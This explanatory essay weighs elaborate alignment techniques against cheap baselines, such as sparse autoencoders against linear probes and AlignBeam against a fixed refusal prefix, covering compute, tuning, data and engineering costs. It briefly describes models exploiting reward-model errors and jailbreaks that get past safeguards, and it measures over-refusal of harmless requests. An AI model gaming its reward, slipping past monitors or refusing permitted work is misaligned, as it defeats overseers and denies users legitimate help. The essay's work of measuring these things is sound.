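# Do elaborate alignment techniques beat cheap simple baselines once their costs are counted?

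## What is being compared

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders, networks that break a language model's internal numbers down into thousands of separate and, ideally, readable concepts. When they tried sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests, a linear probe (one weighted sum of the same internal numbers) did better.

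Other costly techniques in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, have fared similarly when compared with simple methods. Researchers call the simple method in such a comparison a baseline, and a new technique must beat it to justify its extra cost. Cost here includes computing time, labelled data, tuning, engineers' hours and the alignment tax, which is the capability a model loses, or the extra resources it needs, because of a safety technique. Over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests, is one common form of lost usefulness.

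### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a strength called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pre-training, in which developers feed the network a huge amount of text and an algorithm adjusts the weights each time the network makes a mistake. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

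When the model is in use, software splits the incoming text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list then passes through the model's layers. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) describes two additions that every layer makes to the list. One comes from an "attention" step that brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other comes from a small network that works on each position alone. The numbers at any stage are the model's activations. They change with every text, while the weights stay fixed. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

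A program draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Because the draw is random, the same question can get a good answer on one run and a poor one on the next. Best-of-n sampling takes advantage of this variation by generating n answers, scoring each and returning the one with the highest score.

### Ways of changing the answers

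Prompting changes only the input text. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and several activation methods on hundreds of concepts, using the Golden Gate Bridge as an illustration. To make a model mention the bridge by prompting, someone adds an instruction to mention it alongside the question.

Steering alters the activations instead. In one of the simplest versions, a researcher averages the model's activations over texts that mention the bridge and subtracts the average over texts that don't, to get a direction w. While the model writes, the researcher adds a multiple of w to the activations h at a chosen layer, so that h becomes h + αw. The researcher has to search for a strength α that makes the model mention the bridge without ruining the answer.

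Unlike both of these methods, fine-tuning changes the model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example answers and train the model further to predict them token by token. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the effect of training after pre-training with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A model that had only been pre-trained named George W. Bush, then continued with fragments of web text about gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. A version that also had supervised and reinforcement training wrote two sentences about Bush and stopped.

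In reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers, so it needs no example answers to copy. Something scores these answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics or programming, an automatic check can supply the score. Where quality is a matter of preference, the score usually comes from a reward model, a network that developers train on pairs of answers in which a person or an AI has marked the better one. Lambert prints two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation, one curt and one sympathetic. If labellers keep choosing the sympathetic kind, the reward model will come to score it higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the same sort of pairs without a separate reward model.

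A reward model only approximates what people want, and a model under training can drift towards answers that exploit its errors. Developers therefore watch how far the altered model has moved from the original, and the usual measure is KL divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

Here P(x) is the altered model's probability for an answer x, Q(x) is the original's, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. If the original model gives two answers probabilities of 0.5 each, and the altered model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.37 (using natural logarithms).

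Unlearning aims to make a narrower change to a trained model, so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some chosen knowledge. For example, the model might be unable to help with growing a dangerous virus but still explain how vaccines work. Removing knowledge is very different in practice from hiding it, since a model that only refuses to talk about viruses may still answer a cleverer question.

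### Ways of detecting a property

Other methods leave the answers unchanged and flag problems instead. Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NeuroFilter*, built linear probes to detect attempts to extract private information from an AI agent, for example when an insurance agent tries to get details that a patient meant only for a physician. They ran prompts labeled adversarial or innocent through the model and recorded the activations a from one layer. They then used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find the weights w that best separated the two groups. For each new prompt, the filter computes the weighted sum w·a and flags the prompt if the sum passes a threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces probes to diagnostic work, in which researchers wanted to learn where in a model particular information was represented.

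A probe needs someone to name the concept and label examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs neither. Researchers developed SAEs because single units in a network tend to respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis: a model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, provided that each concept is active only rarely. An SAE is an attempt to undo the packing. An encoder turns the activations h into a much longer list z in which almost every entry is zero, and a decoder rebuilds h from z. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, write the usual training objective as the average of

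‖h − b − Dz‖² + λΩ(z)

The first term is the error in rebuilding h, where D holds one direction for each entry of z and b is a constant. The second is a penalty, weighted by λ, that keeps most entries of z at zero. Researchers call these entries latents and guess at their meaning from the texts that activate them. For example, the DeepMind team found one that seemed to respond to question marks.

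The SAE's training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and few active latents. It does not reward a latent for matching a human concept, so readable concepts are a hoped-for by-product. However, an SAE may find a concept that nobody thought to label, which a probe cannot do. Comparing the two on a concept known in advance therefore favors the probe.

A third kind of detector is a separate language model, often called a guard model or text monitor, that classifies the text of the conversation without using activations.

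Researchers commonly compare detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0. A high AUROC on familiar data can fall under distribution shift, when the data a method is used on differs from the data it was built on.

### What makes a method elaborate or cheap

Elaborate methods call for extra training runs, new architectures or specialist staff, and often all of these. Sharkey and colleagues point out that applying sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to a whole model means training a separate network for every layer, typically with more parameters than the layer itself. RL fine-tuning on human preferences requires a reward model and the data to train it, and it can fail in ways that supervised fine-tuning does not. Lambert says it also takes far more compute, data and time,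 but thinks the results justify this. After ChatGPT's release, many papers offered a little supervised fine-tuning as a substitute, and in Lambert's reading, later work showed that this was inadequate.

A cheap method needs little that its user does not already have. A prompt takes minutes to write. A probe needs labelled examples, but language models can now write those. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 per example and used 144 examples per concept, for a total of under a cent per concept. Running a probe also takes little compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) puts a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model, which takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, several orders of magnitude fewer than even a small separate classifier.

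These labels are relative, and they depend on what the user can access. A probe is simple compared with an SAE, but it requires the model's activations. A company that rents a model through an online interface normally can't get these, though it can still write a prompt. Even for someone with full access, a probe takes little compute only when the activations are already available. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) states that its own activation-based detector needs no additional pass through the model only if the text has already gone through that model and the operator has kept the activations. Text from elsewhere needs a full pass. Guard models that generate a verdict as text are much larger than probes, but they need no access to the monitored model's internals.

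It also matters when a method uses compute. Best-of-n sampling uses none to change the model's weights, but it generates n answers to every question for as long as the system runs. RL fine-tuning takes a lot of compute once and adds very little afterwards. The compute needed for SAEs similarly depends on whether they have already been trained. Wu and colleagues downloaded a set that Google had trained, but a laboratory with a new model of its own would have to train them.

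### Three findings behind "the baseline wins"

A claim that a cheap method matches an elaborate one can mean that it is at least as good, that it is nearly as good for far less money, or only that the test could not detect a difference. Authors and readers often confuse these meanings, though each needs different evidence and supports a different decision.

To show that a simple method is as good as an elaborate one, researchers have to give both the same information and the same care. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss CLaS-Bench, a benchmark where the task is to make a model answer in a chosen language. Steering along a difference of averages scored 84.5 when the averages came from raw activations and 42.3 when they came from SAE latents. The two versions intervened at different layers of the model, so the gap ranks two complete set-ups and does not prove that the SAE caused the lower score.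 Careless matching can also make the elaborate method look better than it is. One study that favoured SAE classifiers compared them with a baseline that used activations from the last token only. When another study added a baseline that used all the tokens, the SAEs' apparent lead shrank.

Whether a cheaper method that performs nearly as well is worth choosing depends on how much its extra errors matter to the user. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) tested detectors of harmful answers from a 32-billion-parameter model. Two text monitors reached an AUROC of about 0.995, while four kinds of probe scored between 0.965 and 0.982 at much lower marginal cost. But when each detector's threshold was set with a target of 1 percent false alarms, the probe with the best AUROC flagged 3.9 percent of safe answers, against 0.2 percent for a fine-tuned text monitor, and caught slightly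 fewer of the harmful ones. On a million safe answers, that would be 39,000 false alarms instead of 2,000.

In a case like this, neither method is better overall. Both can be on the Pareto frontier, the set of methods that no other method beats on one measure without losing on another. An operator may also combine them in a cascade, where the cheaper detector runs on every input and passes only the doubtful cases to the more expensive one.

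A tie on an insensitive test is the weakest of the three findings, and the one most easily mistaken for the strongest. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored one unchanged sparse autoencoder (SAE) five times on a standard suite, varying only the random seed. On one measure, the average score was 0.094, and two single runs would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be trustworthy. Another measure in the same suite, averaging 0.80, needed a gap of only 0.008. Chanin then trained four variants of one SAE design from three seeds each. On several measures, the best variant was different for each seed. Two of the measures could also fall during training, which would make an untrained SAE look better than a trained one.

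Scores on general capability tests also vary between runs. Lambert reports figures from the developers of the Olmo 3 model showing that the standard deviation across repeated runs of one model is typically 1.48 points on the science test GPQA and 0.22 on the broad knowledge test MMLU. If two methods are each run once, a one-point gap between them could easily be noise on GPQA but is probably real on MMLU.

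More runs reduce noise, but they don't help if the test is too easy to show a difference between methods. On the kinds of data the DeepMind team had used for training, both the plain linear probe and probes built on about twenty SAE latents classified harmful requests almost perfectly. A gap between them appeared only on new data with unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

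## Counting compute, data, tuning and engineering

When two methods score about the same, the choice between them comes down to cost, and the cost depends partly on how many queries the method will handle. If F is the cost of building a method and c is the cost of running it on one query, the total after Q queries is

T(Q) = F + Qc

F covers labelled data, training runs, failed attempts and engineers' time. The running cost c covers the extra computing on each query and any human review the method triggers.

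Suppose that method A costs more to build than method B but less to run. Their totals are equal when F_A + Qc_A = F_B + Qc_B, and solving for Q gives the break-even number of queries:

Q* = (F_A − F_B)/(c_B − c_A)

A trained classifier can cost more to build than a prompted language model but less to run, so which is cheaper overall depends on the number of queries. In an invented example, the classifier costs $50,000 to build and $0.0001 per query, while the prompted model costs $500 to set up and $0.001 per query. The classifier costs $49,500 more up front and saves $0.0009 per query, so it breaks even after 55 million queries. That takes 55 days at a million queries a day, or about a year and a half at 100,000 a day.

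If a method takes more resources to build and to run than a baseline, heavier use won't make up the difference, so the method is only worth choosing if it works better. This is usually the case for a detector built on a sparse autoencoder compared with a linear probe, because the detector needs the same activations and then runs another network on them.

The formula treats the two methods' mistakes as equally expensive. When they aren't, c should include the cost of mistakes. In the test by Guan and colleagues, the best probe's false alarm rate was 3.7 percentage points higher than a fine-tuned text monitor's. If each false alarm costs ten cents of a reviewer's time, the probe's extra alarms cost about $0.0037 per safe answer, which is four times what A saves per query in the example above.

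### Who pays, and how to divide a shared cost

The people who choose a method often bear only part of its cost. A laboratory that trains a model pays F, whoever runs the model pays c, and users spend time waiting. Researchers mostly face F, since an experiment involves few queries compared with a product. For industry, however, *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) cites 2019 estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that 80 to 90 percent of machine-learning work is running models. The paper adds that training costs still matter where developers replace or retrain models often.

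Some fixed costs are shared across many uses. Wu and colleagues downloaded Google's SAEs, so they only had to count the additional costs. A laboratory deciding whether to train its own SAEs has to weigh the entire fixed cost, F, against the combined value of all their uses.

If a set of SAEs costs $1 million and serves ten projects, an equal split charges each project $100,000. A split in proportion to queries would also be reasonable. Under either rule, no project should pay more than another method would cost for the same job. If a $500 probe would do for one of the ten, that project should pay at most $500, and the other nine must cover the rest. The split should also count only projects that actually go ahead. If only two do, each one's equal share is $500,000.

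### Why measures of cost disagree

Compute is hard to measure. Researchers use the number of parameters (a model's adjustable weights), the number of arithmetic operations, delay or money. Dehghani and colleagues show that these measures can rank the same models in opposite orders, although researchers often assume that they rise and fall together.

One of their examples is a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into square patches and processes each patch as a token. An image becomes 785 tokens with patches 8 pixels wide, but only 17 with patches 64 pixels wide. The 64-pixel version has slightly more parameters (95.3 million against 86.5 million) because bigger patches need a bigger input layer, but it needs only 0.93 billion operations per image against 78.5 billion, and takes 0.11 milliseconds against 7.17. Parameter count therefore ranks the two versions in the opposite order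 from operations and time.

A network applies its weights to every token, so a small guard model that reprocesses the whole conversation at every turn may use more compute than a larger one that processes only the latest message.

Operation counts are a better guide than parameter counts, but they can also mislead. A deep, narrow network may run more slowly than a shallow, wide one that needs similar arithmetic, because it has to work through its layers in order and can do less of its work at once. Processors also spend much of their time fetching numbers from memory. *The Framework Tax* (2023) found that operation and parameter counts often fail to predict efficiency in real use. Industry-wide figures show a similar gap. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) compared chips by memory and communication between chips as well as by arithmetic. On that index, Li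 reported in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than its arithmetic capacity, which rose 2.6-fold.

Delay depends on how much of the work can run in parallel. A system that processes 100 queries together in one second handles 100 queries per second, but every user still waits the full second. Best-of-n sampling multiplies the computation by n but may add little delay if the operator generates all n answers at once. A text monitor that must read the finished answer before the user sees it always adds some delay, even when it uses little computation.

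Prices depend on the choice of hardware. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) presents a benchmark from the University of Edinburgh and Imperial College London that runs realistic agent tasks on chips from several makers. It reports that "the cheapest chip and the fastest are rarely the same."

The right measure therefore depends on the decision. The number of parameters helps show whether a model fits in memory, delay matters most in live chat, and money matters to whoever sets the budget. Dehghani and colleagues recommend reporting all the available measures, since matching models on just one can severely weaken a baseline. In one comparison they describe, researchers shrank the baseline, a language model called BERT, to 20 million parameters so that it would do the same amount of arithmetic as a new 425-million-parameter model. This left the baseline with 6 layers, compared with 40 in the new model.

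### Tuning as a cost

Most methods have settings to choose, such as the layer for a probe or the strength of a steering vector. Each try requires a training run, an evaluation or both, so tuning adds to F. Tuning also raises the score, because researchers normally report the best result they found.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, worked out how much. Suppose that a researcher picks settings at random, and let P(V ≤ v) be the chance that one try scores v or less. The best of k tries scores v or less only if all k of them do, which has probability P(V ≤ v)^k. The expected best score is then

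E[best of k] = Σ v · [P(V ≤ v)^k − P(V < v)^k]

where the sum runs over all possible scores, and the bracket is the chance that the best score is exactly v.

If scores are spread evenly between 60 and 80, the best of k tries averages 60 + 20k/(k + 1), which is 70 for one try and 78 for nine. A researcher who tries nine settings of a new method but only one of an equally good baseline will, on average, find the baseline eight points behind. Another 90 tries would add only 1.8 points, so most of the unfair advantage comes from the first few. The advantage also depends on how much the settings affect the score. For a method whose scores range only from 74 to 76, the best of nine tries averages 0.8 points more than a single try.

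In practice nobody knows the true spread, so Dodge and colleagues estimate it from the tries the researcher has already made. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the resulting estimate of the expected best score is biased and found that it tends to be too low. For example, if two tries score 60 and 80, the formula gives 75 as the expected best of two, because it allows the same score to come up twice, whereas the best of the two actual tries was 80. Tang and colleagues supply an unbiased version.

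The number of tuning tries can affect which method scores higher. Dodge and colleagues compared logistic regression on word counts with a convolutional neural network, a more complex classifier, at sorting film reviews into five grades of sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than 10 tries, and the network did better with more. After 50 tries each, the best scores were 40.5 percent for the network and 39.8 percent for logistic regression.

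For the same number of tries, the networks used more computing time than logistic regression. The best network took 39 seconds to train and the best logistic regression took 1.56 seconds, though on different kinds of processor. At those speeds, a researcher could try about 250 logistic regressions in the time it takes to try ten networks.

Dodge and colleagues also re-examined a published comparison of four models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They estimated that the original researchers' own model would need about 20 random tuning trials to match its published score, while a simple word-overlap baseline would need only 2 to match its own. With a large tuning budget, every model scored substantially higher than published, and which model scored best depended on the size of the budget.

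Readers usually can't check how much tuning a baseline received. Among 50 papers that Dodge and colleagues drew at random from a 2018 language-processing conference, 10 percent reported the number of tuning tries and 14 percent reported running times. Reporting may have improved since, but when a paper omits the baseline's tuning budget, readers still have reason to suspect it was small.

Unequal tuning makes a result harder to interpret when the more heavily tuned method wins, because the extra tuning could explain some or all of its lead. If the less tuned method wins, tuning it more would not reverse the result. A lightly tuned probe beating a heavily tuned SAE is therefore stronger evidence for the probe than the opposite result would be for the SAE.

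Claims that a method is *nearly* as good as one that uses more resources need more care. Dehghani and colleagues point out that the more resource-intensive method may never have been tuned to use fewer resources. In one of their examples, an image classifier reached a decent score sooner with a short training schedule than with a long one, though the long schedule led to a higher final score. Anyone claiming that a method gets most of the benefit with a tenth of the resources should also test the more resource-intensive method with a tenth of its usual resources.

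Two methods are not fully comparable even when they have the same computing budget. People who have used a popular method for years already know which settings are worth trying, and counting the settings they try doesn't capture that knowledge. Researchers also have to confirm the best settings on fresh data, because a setting or a probe's random seed can score highest by chance.

### Data and staff time

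Labelled data used to be a large part of F, but for simple methods it no longer has to be, because language models can write the examples. Wu and colleagues used 144 examples per concept, which would have cost $288 if people had written them at $2 each. That is little for one concept but would be substantial for a thousand, and a detector for something that only specialists can recognise may need expensive labels.

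Other methods need data on a different scale. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch to test whether training text about AI affects a model's behavior. For some of the models, they made about 1 percent of the training text invented documents in which AI systems act well in high-stakes situations. Before any fine-tuning, these models chose the misaligned option on 9 percent of test questions, compared with 45 percent for models trained without the documents. Those questions covered the same scenarios as the documents, but the rate also fell from 40 to 6 percent on questions that had no matching documents.

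The experiments required nearly 15 million generated documents, including those for a comparison condition in which AI systems behave badly. Each training run took about 20,000 GPU-hours on H100s, a common data-centre chip. At an assumed $2.50 per GPU-hour, a run would cost about $50,000.

Tice and colleagues also tried a version that used much less compute. They took a model already trained on 550 billion tokens and trained it on another billion, half of them from the invented documents. If computing time rises in proportion to tokens, the extra training takes under 40 chip-hours. After later fine-tuning, this model chose the misaligned option 15.2 percent of the time, against 13.2 percent for the model that had seen such documents throughout. The team could not afford to repeat runs with different random seeds, so the two-point gap may be noise. On these figures, a laboratory that already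 has a model would struggle to justify training a new one with the documents included throughout.

Tice and colleagues count implementation complexity, along with lost capability, as part of the "safety tax" that affects which safety techniques developers adopt. They expect less resistance to adding documents to the training data, because this fits into the work developers already do and needs no new algorithm or architecture.

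Methods that use activations can require a lot of engineering and storage even when they need little arithmetic. Software for running language models normally returns text, so an engineer has to modify it to read or change activations, then check that the modification does not slow the system down or break after an update. If a model has 5,000 activations per token at one layer and each takes two bytes, storing them for a million 1,000-token conversations takes 10 terabytes. The text of those conversations would take up a few gigabytes.

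Tice and colleagues do not estimate the cost of complexity, and few others have tried. Researchers rarely report staff time. Even Dodge and colleagues' reporting checklist omits it, although they acknowledge that implementation effort can affect a comparison between methods with equal running times.

Leaving out engineers' time matters most for methods with small computing bills. At $100 an hour, two weeks of one engineer's time costs $8,000, while the labels and computing for a linear probe may cost a few dollars. Counting only computing makes a probe look thousands of times cheaper than an SAE, even though most of the money in either project might go on salaries. With salaries included, the probe is probably still cheaper, but by a much smaller factor.

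### Upkeep when the model changes

Probes, steering vectors and SAEs all depend on one model's activations, so a new model generally means fitting them again. The labelled texts carry over, as does some of the software. Prompts and text monitors carry over more easily, though someone still has to retest them. If F_s is the part of the fixed cost that carries over, F_m is the part specific to one model, and the operator uses R models in turn, the total becomes

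T = F_s + R·F_m + Qc

A model's working life can be short. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked models sold through OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. Model developers stopped serving a version after a median of sixteen months. In the example at the start, classifier A needed about eighteen months to break even at 100,000 queries a day. It would never recover its cost if it depended on the activations of a model served for only sixteen months and nothing carried over to the next model. Operators who run a downloaded model on their own machines can keep it for longer.

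The replacement may also be larger, which can raise the fixed cost, F_m. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) proposes measuring how much of a stated resource a method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target. In data on Pythia, a family of small open models, the compute needed to push the attack success rate below 10 percent grew as model size to the power 0.60, so a model ten times larger would need about four times as much compute. F_m thus rises more slowly than model size.

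The exponent varies with the problem. In Canale's pilot on another family of models, the computing needed to correct false answers hardly changed with model size, and the trend for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was unclear. An F measured on a small research model is therefore a poor estimate of F for a large commercial one.

### Falling prices and coding agents

Dollar figures go out of date quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Roodman and Bye of the research group Epoch AI tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The price fell about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about $0.30 per question in January 2025 and $0.0004 less than 18 months later. The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score,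 at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to under 5-fold two years later.

Other measures show a slower decline. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the list prices of hundreds of models, adjusted for capability, fell about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu could not establish any fall in the adjusted price of a completed task, which also depends on how many tokens a model uses. The 40 percent figure is compatible with Epoch AI's because Epoch AI followed the cheapest model at each capability level, while Zhu followed the whole market. An operator who always switches to the cheapest adequate model can expect a decline closer to Epoch AI's figure.

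Zhu found that list prices for models already on sale fell by only about 7 percent a year, and that nearly all of the improvement came from new models. An operator who wants the lower price therefore has to switch models and refit any probe or steering vector built for the old one.

Cheaper computing also moves the break-even point. If running costs fall 13-fold while building costs, mostly salaries, stay the same, the break-even point in the example rises from 55 million queries to 715 million. If building costs fall by the same factor, it does not change. So falling compute prices favour methods that are quick to build but costly to run, such as a prompted monitor. But prices may not keep falling. Sevilla (2026) estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply. A cost estimate therefore stays useful for longer if it lists tokens, chip-hours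 and dates as well as dollars.

AI coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, could have the opposite effect. If they cut engineering time, F falls most for the methods that need the most engineering, so elaborate methods break even sooner. There is still little direct evidence of such savings. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report in which Kelly Hong tested six models, including two of the strongest available, on tasks from the organisation's own work. None met its standard for an employee. Such models could still save employees hours, but the result suggests that people will keep checking the work.

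Agents also cost money to run. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as "soaring", so computing costs offset part of any saving in salaries. Neither source measures how many hours agents save when building a probe or training an SAE. Until someone does, a developer comparing the two methods should include engineers' time in the budget.

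## Counting lost capability and needless refusals

A safety method that is cheap to build and run can still be expensive if it makes the model worse at its other work. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the alignment tax as the fall in a model's score on a set of general tests:

tax = (score before safety training) − (score after safety training)

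A model that scores 70 before alignment and 68 after has an alignment tax of 2 points. The tax can be negative. Canale cites earlier experiments in which reinforcement learning from human feedback lowered the scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but raised those of models with 13 billion and 52 billion. The same subtraction works for steering, which can weaken how well a model follows instructions, and for unlearning, which can damage knowledge it wasn't meant to remove.

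Some of the tax arises because safety training changes weights that also support skills such as arithmetic and coding. Sun and colleagues try to reduce this effect by using a small set of general tasks to estimate which weight changes would affect those tasks, then removing those changes from each safety update. This adds some computation at regular intervals. Their method does not address other causes they list, including the choice of training data, badly calibrated refusals and quirks of the benchmark. A 2-point tax could therefore mean that a model has become worse at algebra or that it now refuses some of the questions.

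### Comparing methods at the same level of safety

The tax cannot rank two methods by itself, since a method that does nothing has a tax of zero. Counting needless refusals has the same problem, because a model that answers everything has none. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built *OR-Bench*, a large test of over-refusal. In one example of a request that a model should answer, a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. To make the prompts, they had a language model write harmful requests and turn each one into five harmless requests on similar subjects, then kept those that a panel of three models judged safe. This produced 80,000 harmless prompts, including about 1,000 especially hard ones. The test also has 600 toxic prompts, which show whether a model is answering everything.

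Across 32 models, those that refused more of the toxic prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones (rank correlation 0.89). If two methods differ in strictness, comparing only their needless refusals will mostly show which one is stricter.

One remedy is to compare what each method has lost at the same level of safety. Canale defines capability cost this way, and proposes that a safety target should also limit over-refusal and capability loss, so that a model can't pass by refusing everything. The other is to vary the strength of each method and compare the full trade-off curves.

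Suppose that method A loses 1 point of capability when it holds successful attacks to 10 percent, and 4 points when it holds them to 5 percent. Method B loses 1.5 points and 2 points at the same two levels. Someone who tests A at 10 percent and B at 5 percent will report that A loses half as much capability as B, although B loses half as much as A when both are held to 5 percent. A is better at 10 percent and B is better at 5 percent, so the choice depends on how much safety the operator needs.

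### A fixed refusal against AlignBeam

Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) developed AlignBeam, an elaborate way to protect a model without retraining it, and compared it with a very simple baseline. AlignBeam borrows caution from a small safety-trained model. For each of the first six tokens of an answer, it mixes the two models' probabilities in proportion to

α·p_safe + (1 − α)·p_original

where α sets the influence of the safety-trained model. The two models may have different vocabularies, so the software converts each suggested token to text and back. It keeps three possible openings, lets the original model finish each one, and has a small language model choose the least harmful result.

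The baseline starts every answer with "I cannot comply with that request because" and lets the original model continue. The table shows the percentage of requests each method refused when applied to Llama-3.1-8B, which has no safety training. Running times are relative to the unprotected model and cover several test conditions.

| Method | AdvBench (harmful) | HarmBench (harmful) | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | JBB-Benign (harmless) | Running time |
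|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 17.5 | 15.0 | 11.0 | 10.0 | 1× |
| Safety prompt | 15.6 | 10.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | – |
| Fixed refusal prefix | 97.7 | 82.0 | 23.7 | 29.0 | 2.4–3.2× |
| AlignBeam, default | 94.4 | 79.6 | 22.3 | 26.0 | 4.6–6.6× |
| Llama Guard on prompts | 99.4 | 98.2 | 34.5 | 38.0 | 4.1–6.0× |

The fixed prefix did better than AlignBeam on both harmful sets, and on two others not in the table. A separate classifier labeled 99.0 percent of the prefix's answers on AdvBench as harmless, compared with 98.3 percent of AlignBeam's.

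The prefix also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. Chawla and colleagues treat this as the main difference between the prefix and AlignBeam's lower-compute setting, which uses a single opening and no judge. But AlignBeam's default setting refuses almost as many harmless requests as the prefix does. It refuses three fewer of the 100 prompts in JBB-Benign and about 12 fewer of the 855 in OR-Bench-Hard, and differences that small could easily be chance.

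The difference shrinks further when the two methods are about equally safe. With α at 0.85 and ten mixed tokens, AlignBeam refused 96.2 percent of AdvBench and 81.4 percent of HarmBench, close to the prefix's results. It refused 23.2 percent of OR-Bench-Hard, against 23.7 percent for the prefix, and took 5.2 times as long as the unprotected model. On these tests the prefix offers about the same trade-off in roughly half the time. Its speed advantage may be larger in practice, because adding a fixed string should take almost no computing and much of the prefix's measured delay probably comes from the test software.

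The safety prompt takes even fewer resources, but it slightly lowered refusals of harmful requests and raised refusals of harmless ones on OR-Bench-Hard. This is probably because the model had never learned to follow instructions.

The refusal counts are rough. The software counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of 22 phrases, among them "sorry", "illegal" and "harmful", so a helpful explanation of what the law forbids could count as one. That may be why a model with no safety training appears to refuse a tenth of harmless requests. The list also includes "I cannot", which is part of the fixed prefix. The scores evidently cover only the text after the prefix, since otherwise every answer would have counted as a refusal. In real use, even a helpful answer would begin with a refusal unless the operator hid the prefix.

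Two other results are easy to misread. With the prefix, refusals on OR-Bench-Toxic rose from 12.3 to 59.5 percent. This is an improvement in safety, because Cui and colleagues, who made the set, describe its prompts as toxic and include them because a model should refuse them. Chawla and colleagues describe the same prompts as harmless and count the rise as over-refusal. On XSTest, AlignBeam raised refusals from 5.6 to 40.0 percent, but a perfect model would refuse 44 percent, since 200 of the 450 prompts are unsafe.

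AlignBeam's reported alignment tax is only 0.4 points on both school mathematics and medical questions. Chawla and colleagues measured it in a lighter mode than the one that produced the high refusal rates, using one opening instead of three and giving the safety-trained model more permissive instructions. The medical model also answered only 13.1 percent of its questions correctly before they added AlignBeam, so its score had little room to fall.

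To put a price on needless refusals, an operator needs to know how often they would happen in real traffic. Refusal rates on OR-Bench-Hard are much too high to use as estimates, because the set consists of harmless prompts that several leading models had already refused. Suppose 5,000 of every million real requests are of this kind. If the refusal rate on them rose from 11.0 to 23.7 percent, that would add 635 needless refusals per million requests. If each one costs the operator a dollar in lost business, the running cost c rises by about $0.0006 per request.

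### Turning lost points into compute

Lost capability can also be expressed as wasted training compute. Over a limited range, test scores often rise by a steady number of points each time training compute grows tenfold. If that number is b, a model that loses Δ points performs like an untaxed model trained with this fraction of the compute:

C′/C = 10^(−Δ/b)

If ten times the compute adds 10 points, a 2-point loss is equivalent to training with 10^(−0.2), or 0.63, of the compute, so the developer has in effect given up 37 percent of it. Recovering the points by training a bigger model would take 58 percent more compute, since 1/0.63 is about 1.58. For a model that cost $10 million to train, the loss is worth $3.7 million, far more than the labels and compute for a probe would cost.

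The result depends heavily on b, which shrinks as a model approaches the top of a test. Where ten times the compute adds only 2 points, the same 2-point loss is equivalent to losing 90 percent of the compute. The result also depends on noise. At the run-to-run variation Lambert reports for GPQA, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. A measured loss of 2 points could easily be a true loss of zero or 4, making the compute equivalent anywhere from nothing to 60 percent.

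The conversion also assumes that more training would repair the damage. This is plausible for forgotten facts, but it makes little sense when a model knows chemistry and refuses to help with chemistry homework, because further pre-training would not directly correct the refusal. It is better to count such refusals separately.

Canale recommends this conversion, giving a negative value where safety training improves the model, but has not yet applied it. The two studies in the same work measure the effort needed to reach a safety target and use capability only as a check. Canale preregistered both, publishing the method of analysis before looking at the results.

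The exponent of 0.60 in the previous section, which has a 95 percent interval from 0.42 to 0.78, comes from a study of Pythia models that classify spam. A model met the study's target for successful attacks only if it also kept its accuracy on ordinary messages within 2 points of its starting value. The compute for pre-training these models grows in proportion to their size, so the defence against attacks took a shrinking share of it, from about 0.3 percent for the smallest model to 0.03 percent for the largest. None of the models reached the target when the developers trained them against a weaker kind of attack, so there is no compute figure for that training to compare at that level of safety, however little compute it used.

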